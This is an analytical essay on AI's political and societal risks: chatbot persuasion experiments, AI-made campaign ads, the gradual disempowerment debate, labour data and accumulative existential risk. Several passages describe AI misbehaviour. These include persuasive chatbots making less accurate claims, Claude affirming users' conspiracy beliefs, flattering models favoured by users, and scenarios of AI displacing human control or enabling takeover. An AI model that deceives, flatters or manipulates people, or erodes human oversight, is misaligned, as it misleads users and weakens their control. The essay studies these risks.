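In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier experiments found for political advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

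*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. This is bad for elections, because a campaign that cares only about winning has a reason to accept the inaccuracy.

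In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with the AI. A campaign has to find voters willing to spend several minutes with its chatbot, and undecided voters tend to be the least interested in politics. A shift on a 100-point scale is also not the same as a changed vote. The experiments show that AI can persuade people who listen to it, but they are a poor guide to how many people it would persuade in a real campaign.

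In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns used AI mostly to make advertisements. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republicans paid for about 90% of the ads. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose this.

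The videos range from harmless substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, so the $187 million figure doesn't measure deception. It also doesn't measure how many votes the ads changed, and campaigns spent large sums on misleading ads long before AI. The missing labels are more troubling, because voters who know that some videos are fake but can't tell which have less reason to believe a genuine recording of a candidate. A candidate caught on film can also more easily deny that the footage is real.

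AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a chatbot that responded to the evidence each person gave. Participants' belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue against the conspiracy theories, but a political campaign could give the same model very different instructions without telling voters.

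## Gradual disempowerment, or losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government, and that people lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing their work. This could happen without a takeover or coup, while the institutions keep working and every AI system involved does what its owner asked.

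Six researchers set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025. A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Paul Christiano had described a similar problem in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He worried that AI would make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which is often not quite what they want. For instance, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints about crime without reducing crime itself. The newer argument is broader because it could apply even if every AI system pursued the right measure.

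### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
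4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the rest.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. If this is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe.

The second claim is the most original. Parents can use explicit influence by voting for a party that promises better schools, but a government that needs engineers and nurses has a reason to build schools even if nobody votes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They say that investment in education, even under autocratic rule, helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies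 two generations later.

They suspect that implicit influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, the claim is hard to test.

### Economy, culture and state

Firms replace workers with AI when it is cheaper, and a firm that keeps its workers may lose customers to one that replaces them. Workers then have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is right, a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence against a later collapse.

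Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas, habits and works of art. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's material might keep such an ideology alive even without healthy human followers. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

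States depend on people for taxes, administration and security. AI could generate the revenue and do the work instead, and a government that declined to use it might fall behind its rivals. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegating decisions to AI could lead to more delegation. Officials begin to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and hand over more decisions, people lose practice at making them, and eventually nobody can challenge the results. The early steps resemble the loss of professional skills, for which there is some evidence, but the final step is speculation.

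Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may improve. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer but control a shrinking share of resources | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials |
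| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters change little | The state treats people as a nuisance and governs by laws they can't understand |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative cultural disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more elaborate and widely seen than ever, but who have little influence over the states they live in.

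Relative disempowerment is not necessarily a catastrophe, because people may be able to regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence on AI does not have to lead to permanent disempowerment.

### Why the systems might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy system might correct an unhealthy one can also spread harm. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Intervening to correct a system can also create a new weakness. If a government regulates culture to protect people from manipulation by AI, it gains power over what they read and think.

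Their final reason is that the same incentives operate everywhere. Companies want cheaper labour, governments want to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people want company.

This argument gives good reason not to assume that the systems will correct each other, but it doesn't show that they will fail together. The connections between them can spread repairs as well as harm, and all three now serve people at least fairly well.

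### A treasury that stops needing wages

Suppose a country has 20 million people and an economy of €500 billion a year. Wages make up 60%, roughly labour's share in the United States according to Kulveit and colleagues, and profits make up the rest. The government taxes both at 30%. AI then triples the economy but takes over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €300bn | €100bn |
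| Profits | €200bn | €1,400bn |
| Tax revenue | €150bn | €450bn |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 7% |

People's wages after tax fall by €140 billion, but the government has an extra €300 billion. If it hands all of that out, each person gets €15,000 a year, which leaves people €8,000 better off on average, even if they own no shares.

But the government's own interests have changed. Suppose a school reform would cost €5 billion a year and eventually raise wages by 10%. It would once have brought in €9 billion in tax, but now it would bring in only €3 billion, so the treasury would lose money on it.

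A general strike would also have less effect. Before, it could have stopped nearly all business, and with it nearly all tax revenue. Now, if AI keeps the firms running, a month-long strike costs the government only the tax on that month's wages, which is 7% of its revenue for the month. If three AI firms split the profits equally, each provides 31% of the government's revenue, so each will have access to ministers.

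People can still vote for the school reform, and a government that wants to win elections may pass it, but the government no longer has a financial reason to want it. How much this matters depends on how far elections alone can sustain good government. The closest evidence comes from states that get most of their revenue from oil.

### What oil-funded states suggest

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Drago and Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth harms the countries that have it. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises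 their argument as the claim that states and companies won't care about people they don't need.

The evidence for a political resource curse is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for accountability, oil revenue pays for repression, and an oil economy doesn't move people into jobs that encourage them to organise.

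Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800, because countries that differ in oil also differ in many other ways. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. On this view, many oil states were autocratic before anyone found oil there.

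Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit that governments in developing countries later captured. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the money rather than how much there is.

This supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Oil seems to help existing autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. It still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

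The oil-state analogy also fails in ways that make AI look more dangerous. Every oil state needs human officials, police and doctors, even if it recruits some of them abroad, so oil states don't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone. AI firms, unlike oil fields, can move and lobby, so power might pass to their owners instead of the government. Oil states are a reason to worry about how a government raises its money, but we can't infer from them whether a rich democracy would stop serving people it no longer needed.

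### Shares in AI firms

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who studies AI-enabled coups, responds in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but points out that somebody would still own the AI. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, companies can keep building more systems until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running them.

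Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own property. An owner can let a system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the money. People who don't understand the new economy could have AI invest for them.

Jan Kulveit replied in the discussion below Davidson's post that it is hard to hold a share of everything while an economy changes radically. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and formal ownership can stop giving the owner real control. Britain collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how much they are or where they go.

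Another participant objected that British kings did not lose power so smoothly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and their successors gave up the rest of their power after seeing what happened to kings who resisted. That history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence, so it is a poor example for Kulveit's purpose.

Davidson also asked why property would depend on the state more than it does today. One good answer is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on shares can't. Many people also own no shares, and Davidson expects that only a small fraction of humanity would own much capital.

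### Taxes, transfers and jobs

Governments could tax AI income and share out the revenue. Davidson thinks they could easily take more than half of what AI systems earn. He suggests giving each person a sum they must by law invest, and letting them spend only the returns, so that people don't depend on an annual political decision. A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders has a similar aim. According to Semafor's *Debatable*, it would give the American public a direct ownership stake in major AI companies.

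Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. People would come to depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for taxes. Alaska is a mild example. It pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved it with a veto. Alaskans could vote against him, and most had wages to live on, whereas people with no other income would have only their votes.

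Davidson's version seems safer than an annual payment because taking away people's investments is more noticeable than trimming a budget, but the same state would still have to protect those investments.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would prefer to keep people in work. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he proposes spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Creating jobs fits the argument about implicit influence better than cash does, because a government can't easily ignore carers whom families rely on. It would help less if AI could do the work equally well, since the government could then cut the jobs without losing anything.

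### Whether AI advisers would warn people

Davidson also objects that it is hard to see, in concrete terms, how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders can ask truthful, extremely capable AI advisers where events are heading. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks a few dozen people could agree to stop gradual disempowerment. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes it easier to punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

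Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control states and large corporations. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. An AI system loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, while one loyal to the US government as an institution might leave officials to rubber-stamp its decisions. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals, which Kulveit's argument doesn't fully explain.

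Leaders might also hear the warning and continue anyway. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines someone who accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for AI taking over afterwards. Those who refuse such bargains could fall behind those who accept them. Even leaders who want to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson then tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment himself. In his scenario, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, and developers stop offering models that tell unwelcome truths because such models make the developers look bad. People also adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because users can check many of an AI system's answers. That gives developers a reason to make the system truthful, and its honesty might carry over to questions nobody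 can check.

Truthfulness might not be enough, because a person's own wishes can conflict. Someone may want their grandchildren to live in a free country but not want to hear about politics. An adviser that avoids politics is doing what its user asked, but the user may still regret it.

Davidson also thinks that much of the work on this problem can wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and to use better AI to address it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would weaken the usual means of correcting course. In the treasury example, a strike would still hurt the government when taxes on wages provided 40% of its revenue, but would barely hurt it at 7%. Waiting is therefore risky, because people have the most leverage early on, when the least harm is visible.

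Davidson thinks that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, assume that influence is worth keeping even when someone else would govern better. Many people would agree, but this is a value judgement.

### All of humanity, or most of it

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

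Others are far more pessimistic. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. Like Davidson's guess, these are personal judgements.

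Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, and he thinks disempowerment could happen even with such AI. He concedes that disempowerment could not happen if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagrees with him even under the first, weaker definition.

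Davidson seems right that the argument explains how most people could lose influence better than it explains how everyone could. In the treasury example, somebody owns the three AI firms, and Kulveit and colleagues don't describe in much detail how those owners would lose control. People who own nothing would lose influence either way, but the difference affects the remedy. Spreading ownership will help if a few owners would otherwise keep their power, but not if everyone loses it.

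It is also possible that gradual disempowerment matters mainly as a step towards something more sudden. One of Kulveit's co-authors says he is interested in it partly because it makes a takeover more likely. People who have already handed over the treasury and the army have less to resist with. (A separate critique, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), examines the assumptions that gradual scenarios share.)

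### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious indicator of lost economic influence, because it can fall even while wages rise. If an economy triples while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, workers' total income still rises by 50%.

The measure has limits. Labour's share also fell in the United States in the 2000s, long before chatbots, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. The measure also counts a chief executive's salary as labour income. It doesn't show who makes decisions, since a well-paid manager may simply approve whatever an AI system recommends.

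Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become.

### Jobs and wages

The United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown add that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings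 was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the whole economy it barely changed.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Semafor's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* names Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's backers, though it isn't obvious which way their support would bias the result.

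Official data are consistent with this. Business Standard's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare sector, the fall was 1.6%. Customer service lost about 130,000 jobs.

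Other studies disagree about AI's effect on employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. It found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations since 2023, with the worst effects among low earners, but it detected no effect on employment. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis in which early-career jobs in exposed fields fell by 4.8% in a year, and a study by the company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI grew their workforce by 10.2% over two years. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, so the Ramp result doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

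AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start an office career. That matters to them, but it is a long way from an economy that doesn't need people. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is less than 1% of American employment.

### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, looked for disempowerment in individual behaviour. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original argument. The team used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. In others, people asked Claude what to say to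 a partner and apparently sent its answers word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it. Moderate or severe risk was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

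Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at a low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, so a company that trains its models to please users may make the problem worse. This is some evidence for Davidson's story about flattering AI.

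The classifications are imprecise. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case rated moderate would still count as agreement.

The link to gradual disempowerment is also indirect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while their members act against their own values, important work could gradually stop serving what people want. But the study measured how well people think and choose, not whether anyone needs them. A person can hold accurate beliefs and follow her own values, yet live in a country whose government would lose almost nothing if she stopped working.

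## Whether smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe

None of the harms that researchers have measured so far, such as invented court citations and a shortage of entry-level office jobs, is close to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harms of this size could still add up to one. If she is right, people who worry about surveillance and disinformation share part of their concern with people who worry about extinction.

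### Two routes to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture of an AI existential catastrophe, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a single superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard thought experiment is Bostrom's machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing stops it.

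Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different places, which gradually weaken society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a triggering event causes a collapse that people can't reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

She treats Ord as a leading defender of the decisive view. In a passage she quotes, he describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment humanity failed.

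Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than they seem to, because Ord is mostly describing an outcome and Kasirzadeh the path to one. In a 2019 talk, Ord described two existential catastrophes that fall short of extinction: a "world in ruins" that can never rebuild civilisation, and a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely. Either could come about slowly. The path Kasirzadeh describes ends with a triggering event that a historian might well call decisive.

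They do differ about a decline with no decisive moment. Suppose that sixty changes in a row each remove 5% of the future's remaining expected value. Less than 5% of the original value is then left, but no single change comes near the threshold in Greaves's definition unless the early changes make the later ones inevitable. Greaves could include this case by counting the whole series as one event, but Ord's wording seems to rule that out.

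### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how a complex system's parts affect one another. She describes four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through connections, a cascade in which the effects amplify each other, and an abrupt transition once the system passes a threshold. She then imagines a world in 2040 that she calls MISTER, after the initials of its problems: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

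The first disturbances look like separate, manageable problems. Criminals hack internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each user. Companies automate so quickly that nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared.

Attackers then combine the hacked household devices into networks that can overwhelm power grids and communications. Unemployment becomes a political crisis because companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Convincing fakes get into private messages, so people can no longer be sure a message from a friend is genuine.

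In the cascade, each problem makes the others harder to solve. Citizens resist growing government surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Automated trading systems react to one another and make markets less stable. The world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc with separate technology and finance, which makes a joint response less likely.

The abrupt transition begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes under the unfamiliar conditions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

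MISTER usefully illustrates how different harms could interact, but it is weak at the two points that matter most. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened world. But the disturbance in MISTER is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy world, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributed. The story also stops at global dysfunction and war. Kasirzadeh says irreversible collapse is then a real possibility, but doesn't explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding.

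She anticipates the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide. But economies recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and research, so it is weak evidence of irreversible collapse.

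Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it directs attention to monitoring and early warning signs. The complexity is a good reason to monitor, but not a reason to believe that the harms will add up. The hypothesis is also hard to test because so many different sequences of events would fit it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need simulations and better ways to estimate how small risks combine.

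### A model of resilience

A small model makes it easier to see what the accumulative hypothesis has to assume. Let *R* stand for a society's resilience, where 1 is full strength and 0 is none. Each year, damage removes an amount *d*, and repair restores a fraction *r* of whatever is missing:

*R*<sub>next year</sub> = *R* − *d* + *r*(1 − *R*)

Resilience stops changing when damage equals repair, which happens at *R* = 1 − *d*/*r*. Suppose also that hospitals, power companies and governments can no longer cope with an ordinary bad year when *R* is below 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like *R* for a whole society.

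| Case | Damage *d* | Repair *r* | *R* settles at | Falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.75 | Never |
| Heavy damage | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | In year nine |
| Heavy damage, people respond | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Never |

With heavy damage and no response, resilience after *t* years is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>. It drops to 0.501 after eight years and 0.481 after nine. If people raise *r* to 0.3 in year five, resilience stays at about 0.6. If they wait until year nine, it rises back above 0.5 a year later, provided that nothing irreplaceable broke before then.

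Crossing the threshold would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. A society at 0.4 is fragile but can still repair itself. If the damage stopped, *R* would climb back towards 1, however long the damage had lasted. In this model, small harms can add up to make a society very vulnerable, but they never cause a permanent loss.

Kasirzadeh also assumes that accumulated damage weakens a society's ability to correct itself. We can model this by setting yearly repair to 0.2*R*(1 − *R*), so that a weaker society repairs a smaller share of its lost resilience. Repair then never exceeds 0.05 a year. If damage is 0.04 a year, resilience settles at about 0.72. If damage is 0.06, it exceeds repair at every level of resilience, and resilience reaches zero in year 52. Between years 20 and 30, resilience falls by only about 0.01 a year, so an observer could easily think the decline was levelling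 off.

In this version, the triggering event can also cause the collapse. A society with yearly damage of 0.04 can stay at 0.72 indefinitely, but if a single shock pushes it below about 0.28, it declines to zero even though the yearly damage hasn't changed.

The collapse is permanent only because repair depends entirely on the society's remaining resilience. If other means of repair survived the decline, such as libraries or help from abroad, the society could recover once the damage stopped. So the accumulative hypothesis depends less on how many small harms AI causes than on whether they destroy every means of repair.

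### Resistance and reform

The model leaves out why *r* might rise, and Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks gradual scenarios have the same gap. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he argues that the scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues, who write about gradual disempowerment, include feedback that worsens harm but none that slows it, and that the societies in them move towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

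Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and American screenwriters have won contract rules on its use. He points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers.

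He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States leaves more to companies. The same technology could therefore have different effects in each place, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

People may even react before the technology arrives. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of an AI catastrophe might instead mobilise enough people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by such expectations.

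He somewhat overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. She allows for local recoveries during the decline, and she says that corrective feedback might contain an escalating process until it crosses some threshold. MISTER also includes plenty of conflict, such as protests, riots and wars, but all of it makes things worse. A fairer complaint is that nobody in her 2040 scenario manages to change the course of events through an election, a strike or a lawsuit.

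But resistance does not always lead to repair. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a struggle over AI could do damage of its own. Suppose a protest movement forces reforms that raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.3, but the conflict raises yearly damage from 0.12 to 0.18. In the first version of the model, resilience then settles at 0.4, the same level it would have reached without the protests.

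Jedlička accepts much of this. He says a government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger, possibly permanently, and that early decisions about a technology can be hard to undo. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that some societies escaped past dangers doesn't show that humanity will escape this one. His critique therefore doesn't refute the accumulative hypothesis's claim that AI harms can interact and weaken a society's defences. It mainly challenges the idea that this would happen smoothly, everywhere, and without anyone changing course.

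Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar position on institutions. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all developed standards and regulators, so people can learn to manage dangerous technology. But they may not learn fast enough this time, because institutions can improve every year and still fall behind the technology.

### Damage without warning

People can respond only to damage they notice. Vredenburgh argues that they may notice too late, using Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, though she calls the second kind "aggregative". Her example of a decisive risk is nuclear war, which a few people with central control over the weapons could start. Her example of an aggregative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank has the power to create.

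Vredenburgh explains that banks kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did not lead to the kind of failure that brings stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point.

This affects two of the four ways to survive that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed. A technical plateau, in which AI stops improving, would protect people from superintelligence, but not from the widespread and careless use of existing systems. A ban prompted by a serious accident might also come too late, because the first serious accident may happen only after the system has lost its resilience. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing whole systems before they fail. Central banks already run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might estimate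 how a country's hospitals would manage if their main AI supplier disappeared for a month.

Some harms may be too gradual for any test of that kind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses "accumulative" in a weaker sense, for harm that builds up through everyday use and need not be existential. Its example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider.

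Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is easy to miss. No memorable event draws attention to it. Its cause is uncertain, since an isolated user may have become isolated by using the chatbot or may use it because they were already isolated. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must choose an outcome, a period and a comparison group, and an average can hide a minority who are getting worse.

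They are right that a sample of acceptable replies doesn't prove a chatbot safe for years of use. But the fact that a harm is hard to see isn't evidence that it exists, and they mention research in which people felt less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. In the second version of the model, a society lasts if the damage is 0.04 but not if it is 0.06. Nobody can currently measure the damage from AI nearly that precisely, or even say whether AI weakens resilience on balance.

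Harm is also difficult to prevent when it comes from something people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this point about a scenario in which AI takes over most jobs. People use AI because it is good at many tasks, and the danger comes from that same ability, so most precautions have to address how society adopts AI and how people meet their needs afterwards.

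### Telling systemic harm from existential harm

A systemic harm can be enormous without being existential. Three tests help to separate the two.

The first is whether the harm reaches all societies. If one large society escapes, it can preserve knowledge, help the others rebuild and show them that another way of living is possible. Wide reach alone does not make a harm existential, since a recession can affect almost every country and be over in two years.

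The second is whether recovery is possible. The number of deaths is an unreliable guide to this because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one of them destroys the knowledge and organisation needed for rebuilding.

The third is whether people can still find and correct their mistakes. A society with enough engineers, equipment and money can still fail to do this if it has no trusted way to decide who should do what. Its backups may also share a weakness with the systems they back up, such as dependence on the same communications network.

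| Case | Reaches all societies? | Is recovery possible? | Can people still correct mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crash | Sometimes, though unevenly | Yes, usually within years | Yes |
| Failed court system | No | Yes, but it may take decades | Partly, through other institutions and from abroad |
| National dictatorship | No | Usually, perhaps after generations | Hardly at home, but still abroad |
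| Worldwide loss of influence | Yes | Unknown | Barely or not at all |

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was systemic but clearly not existential. It did damage across much of the world, yet governments could still investigate it and central banks could introduce new tests for banks. A financial crash could contribute to an existential catastrophe only by helping to cause something worse, such as a war or a lasting dictatorship.

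A failed court system does less visible damage but may be harder to fix, because courts help a country fix its other problems. If judges approve whatever an AI system recommends, citizens can't rely on them to stop an illegal election or an unlawful arrest. But parliament, journalists and voters may still be able to force reform, and the country can copy courts that work elsewhere or recruit people from them.

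A national dictatorship removes most of those domestic remedies, but people in other countries can still shelter exiles, put pressure on the regime and outlast it. The dictatorship would become an existential catastrophe only if it spread across the world or harmed everyone irreversibly, and then stayed in power.

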